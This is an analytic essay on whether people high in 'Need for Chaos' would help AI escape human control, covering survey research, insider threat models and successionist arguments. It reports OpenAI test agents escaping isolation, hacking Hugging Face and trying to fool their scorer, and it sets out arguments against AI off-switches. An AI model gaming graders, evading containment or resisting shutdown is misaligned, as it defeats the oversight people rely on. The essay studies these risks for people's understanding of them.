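# Destructive political motives and support for uncontrolled AI: how to judge the risk and what screening can do

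## The question and where it came from

Some people want to destroy the existing political or social order, either for the sake of destruction or to start again. The Need for Chaos, a survey scale from political psychology, measures something close to this destructive political motive. Since at least 2016, writers on AI risk have worried that people with such motives might deliberately build a dangerous AI system or help an existing one escape human control. They have written mostly about what such people could do, and much less about how many there are or whether they would want to do it.

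An engineer at an AI company who believes that society is past repair, and whose job lets her switch off the monitoring on a powerful model, might be able to help that model escape human control. It is less clear that her politics would make her want to, since she might just as well think the AI company should fall too. It is also unclear how her employer could know in advance what she would do, since most people who talk bitterly about the system never sabotage anything. Similar questions arise about a stranger who downloads a model at home, and about a political movement whose members look forward to collapse.

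### What it means to lose control of an AI system

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine the model's output for any input. Someone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. AI companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

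Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system from causing harm or escaping control, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or cutting a test machine off from the internet. They work poorly once a model's weights are public. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that users can undo an open-weight model's safety training, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

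An insider is someone with authorised access to a company's models, code, computers or decisions. An insider could weaken safeguards or copy out a model's private weights, which would leave the model about as exposed as an open-weight one. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

Their definition of loss of control is demanding. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. (They set apart a "passive" version, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control withers.) An AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power over human affairs against or without human consent, would be the extreme case. Experts disagree about whether anything of the kind is plausible. Bengio and colleagues name three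 conditions for it:

- The system has the capabilities to undermine human control.
- It has a propensity to use them that way.
- People have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and the opportunity.

The engineer in the example can do little about the first condition. She could bring about the second by instructing or training a model to evade oversight, and the third by giving it permissions it should not have.

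In July 2026 a smaller failure of control happened without any such person. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running internal cybersecurity tests on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. The agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to work out how the test's automatic scorer operated so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's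 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI stopped the test runs and isolated the main model involved, so the episode falls well short of the strict definition. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet sustain long autonomous operations. That judgement is now out of date, because the agents in this episode kept a joint effort going for days.

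OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen some of the message-board activity in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. OpenAI treats this as a matter of process and says that "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions. But if someone who saw the activity had wanted the agents loose and deliberately kept quiet, it would have looked much the same from outside.

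### Who might do it: three papers, little data

The idea that people might deliberately help create a dangerous AI entered the AI risk literature through *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), which lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might build a "malevolent" AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted to help defenders prepare, as cybersecurity researchers do when they publish attacks. Most of the eleven want an AI that serves them, such as armies seeking dominance, corporations seeking a monopoly, and criminals seeking a proxy to take the blame. They therefore have strong reasons to keep the system under their own control. Only doomsday cults, depressed people seeking "suicide by AI", and psychopaths who want a place in the history books come near a destructive motive. Nobody on the list wants to bring down a political order and begin again. Pistono and Yampolskiy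 say that what matters is how many such actors there are and how often they will try, but they give no figures for either.

Seven years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argued that "many groups" may want to unleash AI agents or have AI displace humanity. Part of its evidence is that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population. The paper doesn't say how many of them would want to free an AI, so the figure can't tell us how common that wish is. The paper also predicts that people whose livelihoods AI destroys may retaliate, and that people who grow attached to chatbots will demand autonomy for them. Both are plausible guesses, and the second group would be acting out of affection.

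Their better evidence consists of things people have said or done. They quote well-known figures in AI, including the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who hold that AI should or may rightly succeed humanity (a view known as successionism). They describe ChaosGPT, an AI agent that was instructed to "destroy humanity" in 2023 and achieved nothing. They also cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people. Aum is the strongest evidence in this line of argument, since it shows that a group can go from an apocalyptic wish to a mass attack. But it was an organised cult with a chemical weapon, and its members kept control of the weapon until they chose to use it. It is weak evidence about lone employees, and no evidence about whether people who want destruction would trust a machine to carry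 it out.

The newest of the three papers, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), sorts the ways in which AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, a small group of individuals, or the AI itself. Under individuals, Critch and Tsimerman add a claim about the trend, writing that "desires for omnicide become more common". In their account, people practise atrocities in simulated worlds, jokes about destroying humanity spread, and some people come to want it in earnest. Some want justice for past evils such as genocide or environmental harm, while others want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces flawed humans, an end to human suffering, or the feeling of ultimate power.

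The sentence comes from a fictional scenario, and Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as possibilities to avoid rather than as forecasts. Their one historical example, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement of 1991, is weak because that movement asks people to stop having children, and the taxonomy leaves out extinction through falling birth rates. The AI in this scenario also remains under human control. The plotters train it, rehearse with it and use it as a weapon. A person could want to kill everyone with an AI without wanting AI to escape human control, and the reverse is also possible.

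The three papers show that the danger can't be ruled out, which is useful to know if the harm could be extreme, but they don't establish a rate or a link between wanting the system destroyed and wanting AI uncontrolled. Bengio and colleagues, who could draw on the wider literature, accept that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that less human control would be better. But they report "significant uncertainty" about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could succeed.

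### From motive to act

Between the engineer's bitterness and an escaped AI lie several steps, and she could stop at any of them:

1. **Motive.** She wants the political or social order torn down.
2. **Sympathy for uncontrolled AI.** She would welcome an AI system that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down.
3. **Intention.** She decides to do something about it herself.
4. **Access.** She can reach weights, safeguards or a capable enough model.
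5. **Ability.** She has the skill to use that access and to get past whatever stands in the way.
6. **Act.** She goes through with it, and nobody stops her first.

Even when an attitude is common, a chain like this can leave almost no one at the end. Nobody has measured the figures below, which only illustrate the arithmetic for a population of one million. Each share is taken from the people who remain after the step above.

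| Step | Invented share | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | 5% | 50,000 |
| Sympathy for uncontrolled AI | 10% | 5,000 |
| Intention | 2% | 100 |
| Access | 1% | 1 |
| Ability | 20% | 0.2 |
| Act | 50% | 0.1 |

That is one attempt for every ten million people, from a motive that one person in twenty has. At least on these numbers, having the motive is a very weak predictor of acting on it.

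The result is only as reliable as its least certain guess. If a capable open-weight model gave everyone access, the fourth share would rise from 1% to 100%, and the expected number of attempts from the same million people would rise from 0.1 to 10. Staff at an AI company already have access, but 5,000 employees would yield an expected 0.05 attempts if the other shares stayed the same. Those shares would surely differ, since employees chose the work and were selected for it. The share of people with the necessary ability may also change. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the danger of engineered pandemics grows in proportion to the number of people with the skills and access to make them, and that AI assistants could multiply that number. If they are right, something similar could happen here, with the model supplying skills that the person trying to free it lacks.

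A small expected number of attempts doesn't settle how much to worry either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that one individual who releases a capable agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. If so, even an expected tenth of an attempt matters a good deal. But the argument assumes that the capability condition is met, meaning that the agent could stay free despite everyone trying to stop it, and no amount of human malice can give it that ability.

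### Losing control without anyone wanting to

There is a serious case that this attention to motives is misplaced, because loss of control may not require a human sympathiser. Bengio and colleagues call misalignment, in which a system's tendencies conflict with what its developers or users intend, "a more common concern" than deliberate misdirection. A misaligned system could undermine control without anyone's encouragement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists harmful human use as one of several sources of dangerous behaviour, alongside badly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation from training and unsafe institutional incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues describe four sources of catastrophic risk, of which only malicious use requires a person who means harm. The others are competitive pressure, organisational accidents, and the difficulty of controlling systems more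 intelligent than their makers.

Commercial pressure may be the hardest of these to see coming, because each step looks sensible. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes firms and armies that hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, until switching it off would be too disruptive. Critch and Tsimerman imagine the same process ending in human extinction. In their story, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels and machinery replace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve, although no one intended to kill them.

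The Hugging Face incident fits this case well, though observers disagree about its lesson. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see it as primarily a security problem and think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. OpenAI also saw a security problem at first, but now attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). Neither explanation requires that anyone wanted the agents to escape.

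Even when a human helps, the motive may be ordinary. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, an AI system gets a more powerful one from an employee of the company that built it. He hands over the code because a robot has brought him a bag of cash and he is afraid of what will happen if he refuses. He enters the chain at the third step and has no political motive, so a search for people who hate the political system would miss him.

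The objection seems right about priorities. On present evidence, accident, competition and misalignment are better supported routes to losing control than a saboteur with a grudge against society. But a saboteur could still add to the risk, especially when a model is already capable of escaping and the safeguards are holding. An insider may know where the gaps in those safeguards are, or have the authority to make one, whereas an accident would have to hit a gap by chance.

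## Measuring the wish to tear down the political system

The Need for Chaos scale, which deals with the first step in that chain, came out of research on fake news. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) asked why some people spread damaging stories about politicians of every party, including the one they support. They suspected that these people wanted to hurt the political system as a whole, and built the scale to measure that wish. They defined the need for chaos as a desire to start over by destroying order and established structures.

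### The seven statements

The researchers started with 11 statements about upending institutions, tearing down hierarchies and rebuilding society from scratch, and asked 1,004 American adults to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. They then used factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to answer alike, to cut the list to seven. One of the seven is "I think society should be burned to the ground", and another describes an occasional urge to destroy beautiful things. The scale's reliability was 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, so people who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others. That doesn't show that the statements capture a political wish, because statements about a non-political subject could be just as reliable.

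Only three of the seven items are about society or its institutions. A fourth describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster kills most of humanity so that a small group can start over. The rest are about enjoying disasters abroad, being bored without chaos, and wanting to destroy beautiful things. A destructive political motive should show up mainly in the first three, but researchers normally average all seven, so someone who resents parliament can get the same score as someone who just likes destroying things.

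Most people score low. Petersen and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, and the mean in their first survey was 0.17, which corresponds to an answer of about 2 out of 7. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) found in *Mindset to gain* that about a quarter of people in two American samples from 2023 strongly disagreed with every statement.

Because agreement always counts towards chaos, people who tend to agree with any survey statement will look like chaos-seekers. Petersen and colleagues therefore made a second version with two extra statements in favour of order, where agreement lowers the score. Scores on the two versions had very similar distributions, which reassured them. But when Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, gave the longer version to 817 German speakers, answers to the two new statements barely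 correlated with answers to the other seven. They think the new statements measure a lack of desire for order, since a person can be lukewarm about clear rules without wanting to destroy anything. They also found that the original seven fit better as measures of two closely related attitudes, enjoying destruction and wanting chaos in order to rebuild.

People who score higher on the English scale are more willing to do some damage, at least in surveys. Petersen and colleagues ran eight surveys in the United States between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants. In several of them, they showed people real rumours circulating online, half about Democrats and half about Republicans. People who scored one standard deviation higher on Need for Chaos were about 10 points more willing, on a 100-point scale, to share the rumours (estimates ranged from 4 to 19 points) and about 7 points more inclined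 to believe them. Party loyalty made little difference, since high scorers would also share rumours about their own side. They were less likely to say that they had picked a story because it was true, and more likely to say that it would amuse their friends or help mobilise people against a group they disliked. Farhart and colleagues also linked Need for Chaos to sharing conspiracy theories in 2023, but PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* points out that their study was observational and can't show what causes what.

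### Where the wish comes from

Petersen and colleagues explain Need for Chaos as the product of a personality and a situation. It arises when people who crave status, and are prepared to get it by dominating others, feel pushed to the edge of society. Gaining status within the existing social order looks hopeless to them, so destroying that order becomes attractive, especially if they expect to do well in a fight.

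They tested this by asking people how willing they were to take risks for status, how lonely they were, and where they stood on a ten-step ladder of social standing. People who took risks for status had a higher Need for Chaos if they were lonely or near the bottom of the ladder, but the association disappeared among people who weren't lonely at all or who put themselves at the top. In another survey, the best predictor of Need for Chaos was feeling that one was losing one's deserved place in society. Feeling held back was a weaker predictor. After accounting for these personal worries, people who thought their group was losing its place scored slightly lower.

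This is why they call Need for Chaos a "characteristic adaptation" rather than a personality trait. They mean a mindset that certain people develop in certain circumstances and could presumably lose if the circumstances improved. It doesn't come and go from week to week, though. When Petersen and colleagues retested people after intervals of between five and a half weeks and ten months, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.7, according to Bertrams and Krispenz. The correlation is below 1 partly because of measurement error and partly because people can change, so someone who scores low one year may score higher the next.

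The evidence for what causes the wish for chaos is weaker than the evidence for the scale. Almost all of it comes from surveys that measure loneliness, status and the wish for chaos at the same time, so the wish for chaos may cause the loneliness rather than result from it. Petersen and colleagues mention some experimental support, but the main results are correlations. The role of social standing is also less clear than the theory suggests. Fitz and colleagues found no significant link with perceived status, and Bertrams and Krispenz found a correlation of only −0.10.

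In Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux describes an unpublished survey from the 2024 US election campaign. People who thought their status was low scored higher on Need for Chaos, as expected, but so did people who thought their status was high. Arceneaux suggests that the second group fears losing its advantages. That may be right, but a theory that fits both results is hard to test with a question about status alone. The survey does mean that comfortable people can also score high on Need for Chaos. The engineer from the first section could be well paid and admired, and still feel that she is losing ground.

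We can infer even less about individuals from their race and gender. In a survey of 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans, white women had the lowest average score (0.22), followed by white men (0.25), Black women (0.28) and Black men (0.30). Only the white sample was representative of the population, so comparisons between the two samples need some caution. Even the widest gap, 0.08, is small compared with the standard deviation of scores within these surveys, which is usually between 0.20 and 0.25.

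Petersen and colleagues think that different groups develop the wish in different ways. Black respondents worried more about their status than white respondents on every measure. White men worried less, but those who did worry scored markedly higher on Need for Chaos, and this link was stronger than in any other group. Black women who feared opposing the system tended to score lower. Press coverage has blurred these findings. Science News asked Arceneaux why chaos-seekers "skew white and male", and he answered by describing how strongly white men react to losing status, not how many of them want chaos. Average scores are higher among men than women, but they are not higher among white respondents.

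### Rebuilders and destroyers

The best evidence on how common the wish is comes from Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021). In December 2018 and January 2019, they put the seven statements to about 5,000 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom, and just over 1,000 in each of Canada and Australia. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by their whole pattern of answers, and found four groups. This method spared them from choosing an arbitrary score above which a person counts as a chaos-seeker.

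The table shows each group's average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to the statement about letting political and social institutions burn and to the one about destroying beautiful things. The next column gives the average of the published figures for all seven statements.

| Group | Let institutions burn | Destroy beautiful things | All seven | US | UK | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
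| Low Chaos | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% |
| Rebuilders | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Medium Chaos | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% |
| High Chaos | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% |

Rebuilders lean towards tearing down institutions but have almost no interest in destroying beautiful things. The High Chaos group agrees with everything, and most strongly with destruction that has no purpose. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set the Medium Chaos group aside because its members tend to pick the midpoint on other scales too. In the US and UK, they also often admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

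The Medium group averages 3.8 and the Rebuilders average 3.1, so ranking people by total score would wrongly put many who have no clear view above people who want the political system replaced.

Two estimates of how many people want chaos are in circulation, about 20% and about 15%, and both come from this study. Adding the Rebuilders to the High Chaos group gives 15% in the US, 16% in the UK, 18% in Canada and 19% in Australia. In their conclusion Arceneaux and colleagues round this to "around 20 percent", and PsyPost's *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022) repeated that number. Science News used the American one. (The rounded American shares add up to 101%, so the true US total could even be slightly under 15%.)

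Neither number is the share of people who want destruction for its own sake. The High Chaos group comes closest, and it makes up 3% to 10% of each country.

For measuring destructive political motives, both the High Chaos group and the Rebuilders count, because such motives include the wish to start again. The invented 5% in the first section's arithmetic is about right for the American High Chaos group alone, but it should be about three times as large if Rebuilders are included. With every other share unchanged, that would mean roughly one attempt for every three million people instead of one for every ten million.

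Arceneaux and colleagues think the Rebuilders imagine remaking institutions without violence, and Arceneaux told Science News that "they don't want to hurt people". The groups' answers about illegal protest give this some support. On a scale from 0 to 10, American Rebuilders rated their chances of joining an illegal protest about half a point higher than the Low Chaos group did, and the High Chaos group rated theirs almost three points higher. But in the UK the difference was much smaller (Rebuilders were 0.4 points above the Low Chaos group and the High Chaos group was 0.9 above), and the Medium Chaos group gave about the same answers as the High Chaos group.

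The Rebuilders' answers to one of the seven statements make them seem less peaceful. On the fantasy of a disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a few can start again, they averaged 3.5, against 1.3 in the Low Chaos group. An average of 3.5 is slightly on the side of disagreement, and having a fantasy doesn't mean planning to act on it. But it's odd for people with no wish to hurt anyone to be nearly neutral about this fantasy, which resembles the "fresh start" motive that Critch and Tsimerman describe.

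The two groups look otherwise similar. Men and younger people were more likely to be in either group, and both groups wanted immigration stopped. Rebuilders stood out mainly for disliking new lifestyles and, in the US, for doubting the free market. They were also less likely than the Low Chaos group to say they would vote.

A person's party isn't a good predictor of Need for Chaos either. Arceneaux and colleagues found that people in the High Chaos group were more likely to place themselves on the political right in all four countries, but Fitz and colleagues found no link with party in their American samples. In the German-speaking sample, which leaned slightly left, Need for Chaos was unrelated to conservatism but moderately related (0.33) to a left-wing wish to overthrow hierarchies by force.

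The connection may also shift with events. Arceneaux told Science News that high scorers were no more likely than others to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 or 2020. Preliminary results suggest they were more likely to vote for him in 2024, and he doesn't know what changed. In spring 2025, political psychologists at the University of Delaware linked Need for Chaos to support for Elon Musk's cuts to the US government, according to *A need for chaos powers some Americans' support for Elon Musk* (Information for Practice, 2025). It seems that people who want institutions torn down can sometimes get part of what they want by supporting those in office, which is legal and takes no effort.

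### From answers to acts

Sharing a rumour is much less serious than sabotage, and the closest researchers have come to studying serious harm is asking people about political violence. In *Need for Chaos and Dehumanization*, Landry, Druckman and Willer (2023) surveyed 2,003 American supporters of the two main parties across three samples. They asked whether violence is justified in general, and what people thought of a man shooting a woman at a meeting of the rival party. High scorers on Need for Chaos were more supportive on both measures, even after allowing for how aggressive they were and how strongly they identified with their party. The only other characteristic that predicted support as consistently was a tendency to see the other party's voters as less than human. Disliking those voters didn't predict support.

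However, the effects are modest. In the first sample, people who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale expressed about 4 points more support for violence on a scale from 0 to 100, where the average was 7. When Landry and colleagues asked the same people how likely they were to use violence themselves if the other party won a disputed election, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

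Support for violence against rival voters may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the one sample where Landry and colleagues measured it, people who thought the American political system was fair were more supportive of such violence, perhaps because they wanted to defend the system from the other side. Bertrams and Krispenz came closer to the destructive motive by measuring people's willingness to support or join illegal and violent action for their own group. Its correlation with Need for Chaos was 0.35, so Need for Chaos accounts for about 12% of the variation in that willingness.

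Even these figures may be too high, because surveys are bad at measuring support for violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, give two reasons. Questions about "violence" in general leave people to imagine anything from a scuffle to a murder. Some people also stop paying attention and answer roughly at random, which greatly inflates the total when four of the five possible answers count as support. In a 2021 draft, Westwood and colleagues give an example in which nobody supports violence but 31% of people answer at random (the share who failed a comprehension check in their first experiment). Measured support would then be 24.8%.

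With specific questions and attentive respondents, estimated support for political violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% in earlier estimates. Defusing American Anger's *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence* quotes these figures from the published version. Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University later had an AI interviewer ask follow-up questions of people who had said that violence or force could be justified. Most had misunderstood the question, thinking for example of legal pressure or historical struggles abroad, according to Ohio State's IDEA in *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence* (2025).

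Inattentive respondents distort correlations as well as totals. In the draft, Westwood and colleagues estimate that such respondents inflated the links between support for violence and its supposed predictors by a factor of four. Landry and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks, so their results should suffer less from this problem. PsyPost's *New study uncovers psychological roots of partisan violence in the United States* notes that people who approve of political violence may not admit it to a pollster, so surveys could also underestimate support.

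Many more people approve of political violence than commit it. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, a large national survey by researchers at the University of California, Davis, most respondents who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it. Westwood and colleagues count 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, a year with about 1.2 million violent crimes.

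The High Chaos group would amount to roughly 12 million American adults. Even if a different member of the group had been behind each incident that year, about one in 250,000 of them would have been involved. This estimate is crude, because one incident can involve many people, as the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 did, and because the risk over a lifetime is greater than the risk over a year. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be only one in 2,500.

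There is very little evidence about what high scorers do. Petersen and colleagues report one experiment in which people played a game called Hawk–Dove for real money. Two players each decide whether to fight for a prize or give way. A player who fights wins if the other gives way, but if both fight, both do badly. People with a high Need for Chaos chose to fight more often. This fits the idea that they like conflict, but they were fighting to win something. The rest of the research, including the German-language study from November 2026, relies on what people say they would do or approve of. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether this stated willingness turns into action.

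Their own experiments are a useful check on the idea that these people simply want disaster. They used a well-known result from prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices: most people play safe when a choice is about gains and gamble when it is about losses, even if the outcomes are identical. Fitz and colleagues ran one experiment in May 2023, with 2,704 people, while Congress was arguing over the limit on government borrowing. They ran another that autumn, with 3,002 people, around a threatened government shutdown. In both, people imagined that 6 million jobs were at stake and chose between two deals:

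- **The safe deal** saves 2 million jobs for certain.
- **The gamble** has a one-in-three chance of saving all 6 million and a two-in-three chance of saving none.

Half the participants read about jobs "preserved", as above. The other half read about the same deals in terms of jobs "lost", so the safe deal was described as losing 4 million. As the theory predicts, most people (67%) took the safe deal when they read about jobs preserved, and most (about 60%) gambled when they read about jobs lost.

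The pattern reversed among people at the very top of the Need for Chaos scale, who were about 20 percentage points less likely to gamble when they read about losses than when they read about gains. If they had simply wanted as much damage as possible, they should have gambled under both wordings, because only the gamble could eliminate all 6 million jobs.

The reversal appeared only at scores of about 0.9 and above, which very few people reach, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the wording made no reliable difference. The statistical model also assumes that the wording's effect changes steadily as scores rise, so the estimate for the few people at the top depends partly on data from everyone below them. The choice was also hypothetical and concerned other people's jobs. Still, two separate samples gave nearly the same result, and Fitz and colleagues suspect that when a decision matters, many high scorers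 will think more about what they personally could gain or lose than about dismantling society. Releasing an AI system that nobody can control would be a gamble too. If the same pattern held there, people who talk about burning everything down might well hold back once they thought about what they themselves could lose.

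## Telling apart the reasons for wanting AI out of human control

A person who wants society torn down will only help an AI system escape if they also expect the system to do some of the tearing, and the Need for Chaos scale doesn't ask about that. Other people would be glad to see AI escape human control and have no quarrel with society at all. An assessor faced with a worrying remark or manifesto can sort most cases with two questions:

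- What does this person want to happen to the existing order?
- What do they expect uncontrolled AI to do?

The answers separate six positions. The last two columns of the table are inferences from what people in each position believe, because no survey seems to compare their views on AI safeguards.

| Position | The existing order | Uncontrolled AI would | AI takeover | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
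| Destruction for its own sake | Should end, with nothing planned afterwards | Cause enormous harm | Welcome if destructive enough | An obstacle |
| Collapse as a step to a new order | Should give way to a chosen replacement | Speed up the collapse | Useful at first, then a rival | An obstacle, unless they keep the AI obedient to the plotters |
| Successionism | Can stay for now, but humanity should or may give way eventually | Carry intelligence further than humans can | Acceptable to some, if the successor is good enough | Some oppose lasting control, others want careful design |
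| Freedom for AI, or attachment to a chatbot | Mostly fine, if it makes room for AI | Live its own life, or stay with the user | Usually beside the point | Wrong if they involve deletion or forced obedience |
| Preference for AI rule | Should keep running under different rulers | Govern better than people do | Welcome, ideally by consent | Good if they keep the AI honest, bad if they keep politicians in charge |
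| Hostility to AI | Varies, often with anger at companies and elites | Hurt people or enrich the powerful | Opposed | Needed, or far too weak |

### Destruction and collapse

Nihilistic violent extremism is violence motivated by hatred of society or humanity, with little or no political programme. In *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, Peden describes attackers who think shared values have collapsed and the world is meaningless. They often seem to choose their victims arbitrarily, because they want to shock people and become notorious, and they may not mind dying. His examples include the stabbing of children in Southport, England, and a mass shooting at a university in Prague.

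Someone like this has no plans for the future that an AI takeover could spoil. But helping an AI escape might not satisfy a person who wants an audience. Helping a model copy itself to a stranger's servers produces no footage, and nobody may ever learn who did it. If they used AI, they would more likely want help with an attack of their own.

Peden distinguishes this from apocalyptic violence, in which people hurt themselves or others to wake the public up. In 2024 Max Azzarello set himself on fire outside Donald Trump's criminal trial to draw attention to what he believed was an imminent "fascist world coup". He wanted to warn people about a disaster, though his act can look like pure despair from a distance, so his answer to the question about the existing order is very different.

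Militant accelerationists use violence to widen existing divisions and hasten a collapse of society that they think is coming anyway. Smith's *Militant Accelerationism and the Online Radicalisation of Youth* describes the ideology as neo-Nazi. Most of its followers are young, and they believe that they or their descendants will build a white ethnostate after the collapse. The Terrorgram Collective, an online group whose alleged members police have arrested in four countries, spread this message by celebrating mass killers and urging others to copy them. In 2024 an 18-year-old in Eskişehir, Türkiye, stabbed five people while livestreaming, and three of the documents he shared were Terrorgram publications.

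An uncontrolled AI might help militant accelerationists bring society down, but if it then held power itself, they would not get their ethnostate. A militant accelerationist who thought this through would want a model that had no safeguards but still obeyed him. He may not think it through, though. Smith calls the whole vision improbable but notes that it has still led people to act.

The word "accelerationist" can mislead an assessor, because some technologists also use it for themselves. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a movement that wants faster technological progress, especially in AI. Its best-known advocate, who writes as Beff Jezos, argues from physics that matter tends to organise itself to capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. An e/acc slogan on an engineer's profile is not a sign that she wants society to collapse.

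### The case for a successor

Successionism reached a wider public through David A. Price's 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal and Sigal Samuel's 2026 article for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. Price was used to AI researchers who thought they could align AI with human interests and others who feared it would kill everyone. He then met people who didn't see what would be so bad about AI replacing humanity, and called them "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

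The most distinguished of them is Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. He gave his argument in a podcast interview in September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
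3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the last, that greater intelligence brings power, is open to doubt. Intelligence surely helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people don't generally run countries. Even if the argument is sound, it is only a prediction, and someone could believe it and still be horrified by it.

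Sutton has other reasons for welcoming the change. He asks people to take the universe's point of view. Until now, he says, living things have copied themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people can understand and redesign an AI. He counts this shift from copying to design as the universe's fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror. He also thinks the world today is "pretty bad" and that most people have little say in it anyway.

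In the Wall Street Journal essay, he compared AI to a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. He added that if humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thinks its replacement "would be OK".

These views don't amount to a wish for chaos. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which rules out an AI seizing power against people's will. When an interviewer suggested in 2026 that humans would become irrelevant if his new company, Oak Lab, succeeded, he replied, "I don't think that's true at all" (Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). But his complaint about the off button is hard to reconcile with his condition that change be voluntary, because people can refuse a successor only while they can still stop it. An employee who accepted the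 complaint but forgot the condition could do serious harm to safeguards.

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks people should build AI to create a "worthy successor". He has promoted the idea at a 2025 symposium and in an interview series about which posthuman intelligences, in the words of *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him as an example of a successionist who explicitly opposes human torment and destruction. His position gives him a reason to be selective about which AIs escape human control, because tricking its way off a company's servers would show that a model is capable without showing that it is worthy.

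*Silicon Valley Ideologies as a Lens for Viewing Current Events* (Naked Capitalism, 2025) quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of these ideas, who distinguishes pro-extinctionism from what Torres calls extinction neutralism. Pro-extinctionists think AI or some other posthuman species should replace ours. Neutralists think it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. A neutralist has less reason than a pro-extinctionist to sabotage a safeguard, but may also see less reason than most people do to maintain one.

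People who believe that succession is inevitable may see no need to risk prison to bring it about. But some technologists conclude that they should hurry. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil have written that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Someone who thinks like this will probably want to work at an AI company and do the job well.

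### The humanist replies

Critics of successionism can accept that humanity might someday hand over to AI. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), allows that a wiser humanity might choose to do so, but he thinks successionists often defend that modest possibility and then talk as if it justified handing over to whatever AI we get first. Patel pressed Sutton on the same point, saying that a Russian who was tired of the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer. He also doubted that kinship with our successors is enough reason to leave them the future, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to leave it to them.

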